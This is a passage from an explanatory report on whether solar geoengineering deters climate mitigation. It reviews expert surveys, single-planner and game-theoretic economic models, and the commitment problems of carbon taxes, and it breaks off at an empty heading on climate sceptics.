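Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, asked about the trade-off more directly. They invited 883 researchers to a survey in April 2015 and analysed answers from 253. Each researcher divided an imaginary global climate budget for the years to 2030 between four options. On average they gave 54% to mitigation, 28% to adaptation, 12% to carbon dioxide removal (CDR) and 5% to radiation management, which includes stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Even among experts on radiation management, 28% gave it nothing.

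Solar geoengineering experts gave mitigation a share about 3 percentage points larger than other climate researchers did (95% interval roughly −2 to +9). If working on solar geoengineering made people care less about emissions, their share should have been smaller. CDR experts gave mitigation nearly 4 points less (about −10 to +3), so the data do not rule out a substantial reduction in that group. Adaptation experts showed the clearest trade-off, giving mitigation 11 points less than others did.

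Merk and colleagues pointed out that shares of an undefined budget can hide a cut in the total, so someone could give mitigation 54% and still spend less on it. About half the sample also worked in Germany, where the main research programme aimed to assess the technology rather than develop it. Researchers choose their specialism, so those who study solar geoengineering may have cared unusually strongly about mitigation before they began.

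These experts were mostly cautious about using the technology, as were the climate experts in India and the United States surveyed in *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering*, of whom 3% supported deploying solar geoengineering and 35% opposed it. The negotiators probably answered differently largely because Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger asked them about an emergency.

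### Forecasts from within the field

In November 2025, SRM360 asked experts how they thought solar geoengineering would affect emissions. SRM360's *Does it undermine emissions cuts?* describes the survey as informal. The 29 respondents were researchers from its database and others "in the solar geoengineering community". They estimated the most likely path of net carbon dioxide emissions this century and how much solar geoengineering would bring forward or delay milestones along that path.

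Their answers ranged from a delay to a speed-up. For example, if emissions would otherwise fall in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over 30 years, reaching every milestone 10% later would stretch the decline to 33 years and add 60 billion tonnes. At the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne, that would add about 0.03°C.

The survey cannot show which forecast is right. Even a random sample of 29 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on an evenly split question, and this sample was not random. People who choose to work on solar geoengineering may be more inclined to think the work harmless, although some still expected a delay. Their disagreement suggests that knowing the technology well is not enough to predict the political response to it.

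### Ministers, legislators and firms

There is very little direct evidence about the people whose decisions most affect emissions. The negotiators are the closest group studied, and 58% of them worked for national governments, but they usually carry out positions that ministers have set. None of these studies gave information about solar geoengineering to randomly chosen ministers, legislators or company executives and then measured what they did about emissions.

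Policymakers are hard to study, partly because they are hard to reach. Dannenberg wrote that surveying negotiators "basically means asking many people many times". Few of them also had any reason to think about solar geoengineering until recently. An expert interviewed for *Actors, legitimacy, and governance challenges facing negative emissions and solar geoengineering technologies* believed there was "no policymaker seriously talking about it". The British government and the Council of the European Union have since taken public positions, but an official statement that nothing can replace emissions cuts is little evidence of how ministers will behave when the cuts become expensive.

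To test for mitigation deterrence among decision-makers, researchers could offer a briefing on solar geoengineering to a random half of legislators' offices before a vote on climate policy, then compare the two groups' amendments and votes. They could also ask investment managers to value the same gas-fired power station under two climate scenarios, only one of which included aerosols. Lower support for the policy among the offices offered a briefing, or a higher valuation of the power station in the scenario with aerosols, would be much better evidence of mitigation deterrence than students' decisions about $21 in a laboratory game.

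## Economic models with a single planner

Economists often study climate policy by imagining a single planner who decides for the whole world and tries to minimize the total of all costs. Although no such planner exists, this approach shows how much mitigation would still be worth doing if solar geoengineering were available, which surveys and laboratory games cannot do. The amount is usually lower than it would be without geoengineering, and a small model is enough to show when that reduction is good and when it is bad.

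### The simplest model

Suppose the planet will warm by 3°C if nobody acts. The planner chooses an amount of mitigation, A (for "abatement", the economists' word), and geoengineering supplies an amount of cooling, G. Both are in degrees of warming avoided, so the remaining warming is:

T = 3 − A − G

Each extra degree of mitigation costs more than the last, and each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last. A simple way to write this is:

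cost = ½A² + ½T²

The planner should add mitigation until the next small amount costs as much as the damage it prevents. With these formulas, that happens when A equals T. Without geoengineering, A and T are both 1.5, and the total cost is 2.25.

If geoengineering provides 1 degree of cooling for free, only 2 degrees are left to divide between mitigation and warming, so A and T both fall to 1 and the total cost falls to 1. Mitigation drops by a third, but the world is cooler and better off. If the planner kept A at 1.5, the total cost would be 1.25, because the last part of the mitigation would cost more than the damage it prevented.

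Crowding out is the rational substitution that Reynolds and Aldy described. It occurs in almost any model in which two measures reduce the same damage, so it is not proof of harm.

### Damage that cooling cannot prevent

Cooling would barely slow ocean acidification. In the model, only mitigation reduces carbon dioxide, so acidification depends on 3 − A and not on G. Adding it gives:

cost = ½A² + ½T² + ½(3 − A)²

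The best choice is now A = 2 without geoengineering and A = 1.67 with one degree of free cooling. Mitigation falls by 17% instead of 33%, and from a higher starting point. Total cost falls from 3 to 2.33, a smaller saving than before.

The same applies to the other aims of mitigation that McLaren had in mind, such as cleaner air. The more of these aims a planner considers, the less geoengineering should change the planned mitigation.

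### When the planner's choice turns out badly

A planner can misjudge how well geoengineering will work. Suppose that in the first version of the model, the planner expects one degree of cooling and sets A at 1, but the cooling never arrives. Warming is then 2 degrees and the total cost is 2.5, higher than the 2.25 it would have been if the planner had never considered geoengineering.

The opposite mistake also raises the total cost. A planner who expects no cooling sets A at 1.5, and if the cooling arrives, the total cost is 1.25 when it could have been 1. Each mistake therefore adds 0.25. If the sceptical planner also refuses to use a technology that would have worked, the total cost stays at 2.25, which is 1.25 more than it could have been.

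Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering and the two-sided cost of bias*, found a similar pattern in a much larger model. They agreed with critics that overconfidence is a "serious and costly concern", since it leads to too little mitigation and too much geoengineering. But they found that ruling out geoengineering too early could cost roughly as much. Their result doesn't show which mistake real governments are more likely to make.

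Now suppose that the degree of cooling also has side effects that do 1.5 units of damage, through lost ozone or changed rainfall. The total cost with geoengineering is then 2.5, so the world would be better off without it. A planner who controls geoengineering and knows about the damage will not use it. The total cost reaches 2.5 only if the planner overlooks the side effects or somebody else decides to spray. If the planner cannot stop the cooling, setting A at 1 is still the best response, because more mitigation would not undo the damage from spraying.

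Cooling may also stop after the planner has chosen how far to cut emissions. If there is a 10% chance of this, the best choice of A rises slightly, from 1 to 1.05. The sudden warming would also do extra damage. In this example, that damage would have to exceed about 11 units, nearly five times the total cost of a world without geoengineering, to make relying on geoengineering a bad gamble. This threshold would be lower if stopping were more likely.

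A planner who judges the risks correctly and controls every decision cannot lose from having another option, because the planner can decline it. Economists can therefore find harm in a single-planner model only if they assume the planner has mistaken beliefs or does not control some decisions.

### What research is worth to a planner

The model can also represent research. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that geoengineering will provide one degree of cooling and a 50% chance that it will provide none. Without research, the planner sets A at 1.25, halfway between the best choices for the two cases, and the expected total cost is 1.69. If research shows which case holds before the planner chooses, the planner can set A at 1 or 1.5 accordingly, and the expected cost falls to 1.63.

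Research lowers mitigation if the news about geoengineering is good and raises it by the same amount if the news is bad, so average mitigation does not change. This exact balance depends on the simple cost formula. More generally, a planner who already knows about geoengineering and judges its chances without bias has no reason to expect research to favour less mitigation. Research would systematically weaken mitigation in such a model only if it made people too optimistic or drew their attention to an option they had been ignoring.

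Economists have tried to estimate the value of this kind of information. Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2012), in *Climate policy under uncertainty*, built a model around the speed and low cost of solar geoengineering. Because it works quickly, planners can wait to see how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide before they use it. Moreno-Cruz and Keith found that this makes it valuable even if it offsets warming rather poorly or costs a lot, and that modest reductions in uncertainty about its side effects could lower the overall cost of climate change by about 10%. Harding and colleagues estimated that reducing uncertainty about its effectiveness by a third by 2030 would be worth around $4.5 trillion, mostly from less climate damage rather than savings on mitigation.

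These figures hold only if somebody uses the findings well. If governments treat encouraging results as a reason to ease their efforts to cut emissions, and ignore discouraging ones, the research could have negative value.

### How far mitigation falls in larger models

Integrated assessment models apply the same reasoning to the world economy over a century or more. One of the best known, William Nordhaus's DICE, treats the world as a single economy and calculates the path of emissions cuts that maximizes welfare over time. It also calculates the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, which is the carbon tax the planner should charge.

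*An Economic Anatomy of Optimal Climate Policy* (Moreno-Cruz, Wagner and Keith, 2017) concludes that, as in the small model above, emissions are higher with solar geoengineering, but temperatures are lower and welfare improves. Estimates of how much mitigation falls vary widely.

Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh (2018), in *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon*, found that the best policy includes up to 8 percentage points less mitigation and a carbon price up to 15% lower. In the 2015 working paper of the same title, they had estimated that the carbon price would fall by 30–45%, depending on the assumed costs and benefits. Heutel and colleagues had warned in a March 2015 draft that such estimates should be treated with caution because so little was known about feasibility and side effects, and the large revision suggests they were right.

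Emmerling and Tavoni (2013), in *Geoengineering and Abatement*, studied how uncertainty about geoengineering's effectiveness affects the best path of emissions cuts. They described the relationship between geoengineering and emissions cuts as "flat".

Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2021), in *Optimal Climate Policy in 3D*, added both solar geoengineering and carbon dioxide removal (CDR) to DICE. They wanted to avoid treating aerosols as a perfect opposite of carbon dioxide, so they pictured each as an arrow that pushes many local conditions, such as heat and rainfall, in some direction. If the two arrows pointed in exactly opposite directions, the right amount of aerosol would restore the old climate everywhere. In practice they are out of line by an angle θ. With g as the strength of the aerosol push relative to that of the greenhouse gases, the share of climate damage that remains is:

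remaining share = 1 + g² − 2g cos θ

The share of damage that remains is smallest when g equals cos θ. This minimum is about 3% at an angle of 10° and 25% at 30°. Climate models give angles of around 6° for average temperature but up to 30° for water availability. Belaia and colleagues used 30° as their main case to avoid overstating the technology's benefits. They also assumed a cost of 0.1% of world output, or about $130 billion a year, for each watt per square metre of sunlight reflected, to cover aircraft, monitoring and harm to health.

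In this main case, geoengineering reduced total mitigation between 2020 and 2050 by 26%, while CDR alone reduced it by 4%. The table shows the planner's best policy under different assumptions, all with CDR available.

| Assumption | Emissions peak | Net zero emissions | Highest warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solar geoengineering | 2050 | 2100 | 3.6°C |
| Main case (30°) | 2062 | 2126 | 1.5°C |
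| Main case with side effects and costs doubled | 2059 | 2116 | 1.8°C |
| More effective geoengineering (10°) | 2089 | 2199 | 1.0°C |

The planner delays net zero for longer when the technology works better, by a century in the most favourable case. Few supporters of geoengineering would recommend such a delay, and the result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. For example, the damage formula has no separate term for ocean acidification, and the model assumes that spraying will be done competently for as long as it is needed.

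The baseline is also unusual, because without geoengineering the planner in DICE lets warming reach 3.6°C, far above the limits governments agreed in Paris. When Belaia and colleagues instead required the planner to stay within 2°C and limited geoengineering to one watt per square metre, geoengineering replaced only 14% of mitigation and CDR while cutting the cost of the policy by 43%. A government with a firm temperature target therefore has less room to substitute geoengineering for mitigation and CDR.

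Belaia and colleagues wrote that there is "simply no room for moral hazard" in a model with one decision-maker and that their planner "is a fiction", and they did not claim to have answered the moral hazard objection. They proposed defining moral hazard as any reduction in mitigation below its level in the best policy that includes geoengineering and carbon dioxide removal. This definition separates harmful reductions from sensible ones, but it also counts as moral hazard any shortfall that would have existed without geoengineering.

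### Geoengineering as a put option

The most detailed recent model is in *The Geoengineering Put*, a working paper by Hartzmark and Shue dated 16 November 2026. The planner sets a worldwide carbon tax but does not decide whether to use geoengineering. When warming reaches 2°C, a country that suffers badly from heat starts spraying, or threatens to until others join in. The programme then holds the temperature at 2°C however much carbon dioxide accumulates.

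A put option is a financial contract that limits its owner's losses if an asset falls in value. Geoengineering resembles one because it limits the damage from warming. Hartzmark and Shue call the warming it masks "ecological debt" because all of that warming returns if the spraying stops.

They compared three regimes:

| Regime | Geoengineering | Risk that it stops | Social cost of carbon at 600 ppm |
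|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not exist | – | $121 a tonne |
| 2 | Starts at 2°C | None | $33 a tonne |
| 3 | Starts at 2°C | 0.5% a year | Between the two |

The model starts with 427 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air, and spraying begins at about 512 ppm.

In Regime 2, another tonne of carbon dioxide causes no further warming once spraying has begun, so the optimal carbon tax falls steeply. It stays above zero because Hartzmark and Shue included damage from acidification. They call this fall a "moral hazard channel", although in the terms used here it is rational substitution.

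In Regime 3, the 0.5% annual risk gives a programme an average life of 200 years and about a 22% chance of stopping within 50 years. If it stops, nobody restarts it, and the temperature jumps to the level it would have reached without spraying. The economy also permanently loses about 1% of its productivity if the programme ends at 600 ppm, 5% at 700 ppm and 12.5% at 800 ppm. Each extra tonne of emissions therefore makes a possible shutdown more damaging, which gives the planner a reason to tax carbon again.

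The model also allows for two technological breakthroughs, very cheap clean energy (represented by fusion) and very cheap CDR. Either can arrive at any time, and each is more likely to arrive when its inventors expect larger profits. Geoengineering reduces those profits by lowering the price of carbon.

### What the model predicts today and later

Compared with a world without geoengineering, the prospect of it lowers today's social cost of carbon by about 3.4%, or a little over $2 from about $70. It also raises the present value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5%. Both changes come entirely from expectations, since no geoengineering has been deployed in the model at this stage.

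The effects grow as the start of spraying approaches. At 512 ppm, the carbon tax is 45% lower than it would be without geoengineering, and fossil fuel companies are worth 59% more. They then shrink and eventually reverse:

| Carbon dioxide | What changes, compared with a world without geoengineering |
|---|---|
| 512 ppm | Spraying begins |
| 665 ppm | The social cost of carbon becomes higher |
| 667 ppm | Fossil fuel companies become less valuable |
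| 706 ppm | The reward for inventing cheap CDR becomes larger |
| 831 ppm | Welfare becomes lower |

At high greenhouse gas concentrations, the planner should cut emissions more than if geoengineering had never existed, because geoengineering is masking so much warming. Fossil fuel companies then become what Hartzmark and Shue call "toxic assets".

For the long period between the start of spraying and the point when CO2 reaches 706 ppm, geoengineering discourages research on CDR by reducing the reward for inventing a cheap form of it, even though only CDR can clear the ecological debt. But the average wait for a breakthrough, counted from today, rises only from 49 years to 50.

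CDR can itself weaken mitigation in this model, because the carbon price falls and emissions rise when it becomes available. Without cheap clean energy as well, new emissions cancel out the removal at about 644 ppm, so the carbon dioxide concentration never falls far enough to end the spraying. Even with both breakthroughs at 650 ppm, the chance of winding down the programme before it collapses is only 64%.

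Hartzmark and Shue suggest that the prospect of geoengineering may help explain why real carbon taxes are so low and why investors still value fossil fuel companies highly. The effect on taxes, a reduction of about $2, is too small to explain why governments charge far less than $70 or nothing at all. The effect on share prices is larger, but they do not test it against market data.

Optimistic assumptions about technology also keep today's effects small. In the model, a breakthrough in CDR removes 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at no operating cost. Hartzmark and Shue cite a survey in which experts' median forecast for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air was 1.69 billion tonnes a year by 2050, at considerable cost. When they assumed no breakthroughs in either technology, the prospect of geoengineering lowered today's social cost of carbon by 14% and raised the value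 of fossil fuel companies by 37%.

### How firm is the gain in welfare?

In the main case, the world is better off with geoengineering than without it, despite the lower carbon tax and the risk of collapse. The gain is equivalent to 0.015% of consumption when measured from today, or roughly $15 billion a year in the model's $100 trillion economy, and 0.19% when measured from when spraying begins. The gain measured from today is small partly because a breakthrough often arrives before anyone needs to spray.

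The gain remained positive under all 16 alternative sets of assumptions in Hartzmark and Shue's main comparison. These included doubling the productivity loss at 800 ppm to 25% and letting the risk of stopping rise with the amount of cooling.

Hartzmark and Shue found that two changes reversed the result together but not separately. They shortened the average life of a programme from 200 years to 25, which means a 4% chance of stopping each year. They also made a collapse more damaging at moderate concentrations, raising the productivity loss at 600 ppm from about 1% to about 3%. With both changes, geoengineering lowered welfare by 0.006% measured from today and by 0.07% measured from the start of spraying.

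Whether a 25-year life is unrealistic is a political judgement. The spraying might have to continue through wars, changes of government and public anger over any bad harvest that people blamed on it. But governments would have strong reasons to keep a programme going once stopping became dangerous, and the model does not allow them to restart one. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that nobody has good evidence about the size of the productivity loss.

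Side effects could matter more than either change. The model omits the cost of harm that spraying causes while it continues, and Hartzmark and Shue note that including it would make geoengineering less attractive at every stage. The allowance Belaia and colleagues made for costs and side effects works out to roughly 0.12% of world output per degree of cooling. The two models are not directly comparable, but a cost of that size is sizeable compared with a gain of 0.19%.

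The model also leaves out most of what critics mean by mitigation deterrence. In the main case, every government charges the full social cost of carbon. Hartzmark and Shue also tried versions in which governments charge only half of it, and the gain from geoengineering more than doubled, to 0.038%, because a world with weak climate policy has more warming to mask. But governments in those versions charge half with or without geoengineering. The paper doesn't test critics' main fear, which is that the fraction would fall, for instance from half to a third, as politicians and companies used geoengineering as an excuse.

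Hartzmark and Shue argue that their results challenge proposals to prohibit geoengineering experiments and deployment, since a world without geoengineering would not necessarily be better off. Their comparison bears more directly on deployment than on research, because nobody can ever spray in Regime 1, whereas a ban on research would leave a desperate country free to spray with less knowledge of the risks. Hartzmark and Shue argue that people who expect geoengineering to be catastrophic also have a reason to support research, because such a country would hold back only if it saw convincing evidence that spraying would harm it.

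## Strategic models of countries and generations

Governments have to anticipate how other governments, companies and later generations will act, which models with a single global planner leave out. Economists study these interactions with game theory, and in their models solar geoengineering can raise or lower mitigation.

### A two-country example

Suppose country R can cut its emissions at a cost of 3 and then suffers no climate damage. If it doesn't, country V, which is far more vulnerable to warming, sprays aerosols. R then suffers climate damage of 1 plus harm s from side effects such as weaker rains. Cutting emissions is better for R if 1 + s is more than 3, so R cuts them if s is greater than 2.

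Whether this is more or less mitigation than before depends on the damage R would have suffered from unabated warming if nobody could spray:

| R's damage from unabated warming, without spraying | If nobody can spray | If V can spray, s = 1 | If V can spray, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | R does not abate | R does not abate | R abates |
| 4 | R abates | R does not abate | R abates |

When the damage from unabated warming is 2, fear of the side effect makes R abate when it otherwise would not. When that damage is 4, spraying with only a mild side effect lets R stop abating. More generally, let c be the cost of abating, u the damage from unabated warming, m the climate damage that remains after spraying, and s the damage from the side effect. Geoengineering raises R's mitigation if u < c < m + s and lowers it if m + s < c < u.

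R is better off if it stops abating, because its cost falls from 3 to 2. V may be worse off, because it has to protect itself with aerosols instead of benefiting from R's emissions cuts.

The example also assumes that V would rather spray than tolerate the warming, and that V would no longer want to spray once R cuts emissions. If the first assumption is false, R has no side effect to prevent, and if the second is false, R cannot prevent the side effect by cutting emissions.

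### Cutting emissions to prevent spraying

In *The Tuvalu Syndrome*, Millard-Ball (2011) named this kind of threat after Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state that rising seas could make uninhabitable. Such a state might use solar geoengineering even if the side effects were serious, and other countries might cut emissions far enough to remove its reason for doing so.

In his formal model, identical countries move in four stages. First, each country decides whether to join a climate treaty. Members then choose their mitigation together, non-members choose theirs, and finally each country decides whether to geoengineer. If several want to, one is chosen at random to do it. The country that geoengineers gains, and every other country suffers damage d.

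In an example with ten countries based on his formulas, each unit of mitigation is worth 1 to every country, and abating q units costs a country ½q². Without geoengineering, three countries form a treaty and abate 3 units each, while the other seven abate 1 each. The total is 16 units, far below the 100 that would be best for all ten together.

Now suppose geoengineering is worth 20 − Q to the country that does it, where Q is total mitigation. When Q is 16, geoengineering is worth 4, so some country will do it. If all ten countries join the treaty and abate 2 units each, Q reaches 20 and no country has a reason to geoengineer. A country that dropped out and abated only 0.9 would gain about 0.6, but would face a 90% chance that another country's geoengineering harms it by d. All ten countries therefore stay in the treaty if d is above about 0.67, and mitigation rises by a quarter, from 16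 to 20. If d is lower, some country geoengineers and mitigation falls from 16 to 14.4.

Even with a high d, countries can get stuck with low mitigation and geoengineering, though they would all prefer the full treaty. If everyone else is abating too little, a country outside the treaty would have to raise its own mitigation from 0.9 to 6.5 units to close the gap alone. Millard-Ball claimed only that a rise in mitigation was as plausible as a fall.

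Urpelainen (2012), in *Geoengineering and global warming*, assumed that governments can cut emissions now, but that geoengineering becomes available only later, when a major power can use it alone and hurt other countries. Under these assumptions, he found that countries may be tempted to cut emissions early to prevent a harmful geoengineering race.

*Mitigation and the Geoengineering Threat* (Moreno-Cruz, 2015) models two countries that choose mitigation in one period and geoengineering in the next. If the countries are similar, the prospect of geoengineering gives each a stronger incentive to leave mitigation to the other, because they want similar amounts of cooling and have little to fear from each other's choices. If climate change and geoengineering harm the two countries differently, mitigation can rise, even to inefficiently high levels.

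The two-country example shows how a country can mitigate too much. Suppose unabated warming would cost R 2 and V 0.5, and V could avoid its loss by spraying. If the side effect of spraying would cost R 4, R pays 3 to abate so that V won't spray, although doing nothing would have cost the two countries 2.5 in total. R would do better to pay V a little over 0.5 not to spray, if it could trust V to keep the agreement.

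### How research could remove the threat

If countries abate because they fear geoengineering's side effects, research could lower mitigation by settling whether that fear is justified. Fabre and Wagner (2020) made this argument with a simple model in *Geoengineering in climate negotiations*. Two countries, or groups of countries, face three possible outcomes: high mitigation (H), low mitigation (L) and geoengineering (G). High mitigation requires both countries to choose it, but either can impose geoengineering on the other.

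Without geoengineering, a country that prefers L to H can hold mitigation down. The table lists each country's preferences from best to worst and shows the outcome when geoengineering is available.

| What countries believe about geoengineering | Less vulnerable country | More vulnerable country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | L, H, G | H, G, L | High mitigation |
| Safe | L, G, H | H, G, L | Geoengineering |
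| Catastrophic | L, H, G | H, L, G | Low mitigation |

In the risky case, the vulnerable country would use geoengineering if mitigation stayed low. The less vulnerable country would prefer low mitigation, but it fears geoengineering enough to accept high mitigation. High mitigation ends if research shows that geoengineering is safe, because the less vulnerable country no longer fears it. It also ends if research shows that geoengineering would be catastrophic, because the vulnerable country no longer threatens to use it.

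This argument against research is more serious than any in the single-planner models, where good and bad news about the technology have opposite effects on mitigation, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Fabre and Wagner acknowledge that the model rules out combining moderate geoengineering with high mitigation, an option that may tempt governments to give up some mitigation. Their model also sets world mitigation at the level of the least ambitious country, whereas real emissions cuts add up, so one country can cut deeply while another does little.

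The game that Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy ran with students in 2023 supports only part of the prediction. Students contributed less to mitigation when geoengineering was very likely to work than when it was risky, but their contributions stayed high when it was almost certain to fail.

Fear of geoengineering can also make cooperation harder. Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, studied a contest over temperature between a camp that wants cooling and one that wants a little warming. Without an agreement, each camp partly cancels the other's efforts. In one example, they use three units of effort in total to lower the temperature by a third of a unit, so both gain from an agreement. But the riskier they think geoengineering is, the less of it they use without an agreement, and the less they lose if the agreement breaks down. Greater fear therefore makes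 a geoengineering agreement less stable, although it helps stabilize an emissions treaty in Millard-Ball's model.

### Would the threat work?

A small, desperate state may not be able to carry out its threat. The law professor Edward Parson argues that people have overstated the risk of small states acting alone. Spraying takes years of flights, which other countries could see and respond to with sanctions or force. Millard-Ball considered a military response plausible, but thought it less likely if the country spraying was as powerful as the United States or China, or if voters elsewhere sympathised with a state fighting for survival.

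Countries could also respond with counter-geoengineering, cancelling the cooling by, for instance, releasing a warming gas. Heyen et al. (2018) found that this option makes it harder for the country that wants the most cooling to set the temperature for everyone. But it could lead to a moratorium or to a "climate clash" in which countries escalate opposing interventions.

Other countries might also respond to a vulnerable country's threat by joining in the spraying, as Hartzmark and Shue allow. This could satisfy the vulnerable country without mitigation, so the threat would bring geoengineering forward and might not reduce emissions.

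In the models, high mitigation arrives in time to make spraying unnecessary, but real emissions cuts lower future warming gradually. Reaching zero emissions ten years sooner, along a straight line from today's level, would avoid only about 0.09°C of warming. A country already suffering deadly heat might therefore spray even if others cut emissions, and governments that expect this lose the incentive to cut emissions to prevent spraying. The threat of spraying is more likely to strengthen mitigation if governments take it seriously decades before anyone is ready to spray.

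### What one generation leaves to the next

Generations can affect each other's choices in a similar way. People alive now decide how much carbon dioxide to leave behind and whether to develop solar geoengineering to mask its effects. Later generations decide whether to use the technology. In *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013) asked what the present generation should do if it expects the next one to be too willing to use it.

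They gave several reasons to expect this. Leaders may panic in a climate emergency or want to justify money already spent, and researchers and companies may lobby for the technology they developed. People who grow up with the technology may also mind its side effects less.

In their model, the rise in atmospheric carbon without mitigation is 1, and the present generation avoids a share A of it at a cost of A². It can also pay a fixed cost to develop solar geoengineering. Nature then reveals whether the climate is very sensitive to carbon, and the next generation offsets a share D of the carbon by spraying. The remaining harm is:

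harm = λ²(1 − A − D)² + ρD

λ is the sensitivity of the climate and ρ is the side-effect damage per unit of spraying. A bias β means the next generation counts only a fraction (1 − β) of the side effects. If it sprays, it stops when the carbon not offset by spraying has fallen to (1 − β)ρ / 2λ². More bias therefore means more spraying. If the present generation has already cut the carbon to that level, the next one has no reason to spray.

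One of the paper's examples has a 10% chance that the climate is twice as sensitive as otherwise, and a ρ of 1.15. If developing the technology costs nothing, the formulas give these results:

| Bias of the next generation (β) | Develop the technology? | Share of carbon the present generation avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | Yes | 50.4% |
| 0.14 to 0.26 | Yes | Rises from 50.4% to 57.5% |
| 0.26 to 0.41 | Yes | 57.5% |
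| Above 0.41 | No | 56.5% |

With little or no bias, developing the technology lowers mitigation by about 6 percentage points, from 56.5% to 50.4%. This is the same rational substitution as in the single-planner models. With a moderate bias, the present generation cuts emissions more so that the next one has less reason to spray. With a strong bias, the best choice is not to develop the technology, even if development is free. If development costs money, not developing it becomes the best choice at a lower level of bias.

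Goeschl and colleagues emphasised that mitigation can be higher with research than without it. In this example, it is only 1 point higher, and only over a narrow range. The result also depends on the present generation counting the next generation's losses in full and cutting emissions to protect that generation from its own bad judgement. People who worry about mitigation deterrence mostly have in mind a present generation that cares less about the next one.

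*Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management* (Quaas, Quaas and colleagues, 2017) also models research, mitigation and deployment across generations. In the model, nobody knows how bad climate change will be, and research may show either that aerosols reduce the damage or that they do more harm than good. Acemoglu and Rafey (2023), in *Mirage on the horizon*, cite the model as showing that geoengineering may be harmful if the planner uses hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting gives extra weight to the present, so each generation wants the next to be more patient than it will be.

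An invented example shows how that could make research harmful. Suppose each generation counts all later losses at half their value. The second generation can abate at a cost of 3, which would spare the third a loss of 8. It counts that loss as 4, so it abates. If geoengineering reduces the third generation's loss to 5, the second counts it as 2.5 and does not abate.

For the first generation, both the cost of 3 and the loss of 5 are in the future, so it halves both and would still prefer abatement. It cannot make the second generation abate, but it can choose not to develop the technology. Although the technology works in this example, having it leads to a loss of 5 instead of a cost of 3.

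### Governments that cannot commit to a carbon tax

Governments have a similar problem with companies. A firm that builds a clean steel plant needs carbon to be expensive for decades, but no government can guarantee that. Acemoglu and Rafey point to Australia, which repealed its carbon tax in 2014, and to Spain, which broke its promises on solar subsidies after the cost of solar power fell unexpectedly. The Spanish case is the closer parallel because a change in technology led the government to change its policy.

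Suppose a clean plant is profitable only if the firm expects an average carbon tax above $80 a tonne. The government promises $100, but the firm sees a 40% chance that solar geoengineering will work and that the tax will then drop to $40. The firm therefore expects an average tax of 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $40 = $76 and does not build the plant. Emissions rise even though nobody has deployed solar geoengineering or changed a law.

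In Acemoglu and Rafey's model, firms decide whether to invest in clean technology, and a well-meaning government then sets the carbon tax. Each firm's investment makes clean technology cheaper for later firms, so the government would like to encourage investment by promising a high tax. But once firms have invested, the government's best choice is a tax equal to the damage from one more tonne of emissions. Firms expect this and invest too little, even without geoengineering.

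Geoengineering makes the problem worse by reducing the damage from an extra tonne of carbon, which lowers the tax. Firms then reduce clean investment, and carbon builds up until an extra tonne does enough damage to bring the tax back to the level at which investing is profitable.

Suppose a carbon stock of S does damage of ½S², so that one more unit adds damage of S. If firms invest only at a tax of 2, the stock settles at 2 and total damage is 2.

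- Carbon dioxide removal (CDR) that takes out one unit changes the damage to ½(S − 1)². The stock rises to 3 and total damage is still 2.
- Solar geoengineering that halves the damage from any given stock changes it to ¼S². The stock rises to 4 and total damage doubles to 4.

Total damage doubles even though the technology works as promised. The harm arises "precisely because the breakthroughs will be realized", as Acemoglu and Rafey put it, whereas most critics worry about aerosols that fail or have harmful side effects. With CDR, total damage stays the same, but society can still lose because firms invest even less in clean technology.

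Acemoglu and Rafey also fitted a fuller version of the model to world emissions and Nordhaus's estimates of climate damage. In this version, which they call "primarily illustrative", carbon dioxide removal probably improved welfare, while solar geoengineering substantially reduced clean investment, raised emissions and made the world worse off. The harm is not a general result, since Hartzmark and Shue found a small welfare gain in their main case, using a model in which expected carbon prices also drive innovation.

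A government that could bind its successors to a carbon tax would avoid much of the problem. Subsidizing clean technology also helps, but Acemoglu and Rafey found that geoengineering can still do harm when governments do so.

### Which assumptions matter most

Between countries, solar geoengineering's effect on mitigation depends mainly on how much governments fear each other's aerosols compared with the cost of cutting emissions, but also on whether anyone would actually spray them and whether emissions cuts could prevent it. Between generations, the effect depends on how much the present generation cares about later ones and how wisely it expects them to use the technology. For companies, it depends on how much the prospect of geoengineering lowers the carbon price they expect.

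No one has good measurements of the preferences and responses that these models assume. Climate models can estimate how aerosols might change rainfall in a given country, but not how much its government would fear the change. No country has ever threatened to spray aerosols, so there is no record of how others respond. Surveys of today's voters cannot measure the preferences of a generation that grows up with the technology.

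The effect on companies is probably the easiest to study, because investment and carbon prices are recorded. Acemoglu and Rafey cite evidence from carmakers and solar installers that clean investment now makes later clean technology cheaper. It is much harder to tell how much the prospect of geoengineering has already lowered the carbon price investors expect, because governments have many other reasons to keep that price low.

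Asking governments directly would not help much either. A vulnerable country has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to spray, since the threat may lead others to cut emissions more. A country that fears the side effects has a reason to hide its fear, since admitting it would invite more threats.

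## Climate sceptics and fossil fuel interests as promoters of geoengineering

A politician can cite solar geoengineering as a reason not to cut emissions without believing in it or expecting anyone to build it. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House, made a similar argument in 2008 when he urged the Senate to reject a bill that would have capped emissions. Such an argument could weaken mitigation even if public opinion stayed the same, because it only has to persuade legislators.

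Some American conservatives argued, mainly between 2007 and 2017, that geoengineering could be used instead of cutting emissions. Most climate sceptic groups hardly mentioned geoengineering, though critics often assume that sceptics and oil companies make this argument constantly. Many Republicans now want to ban geoengineering.

### Why an untested idea is enough

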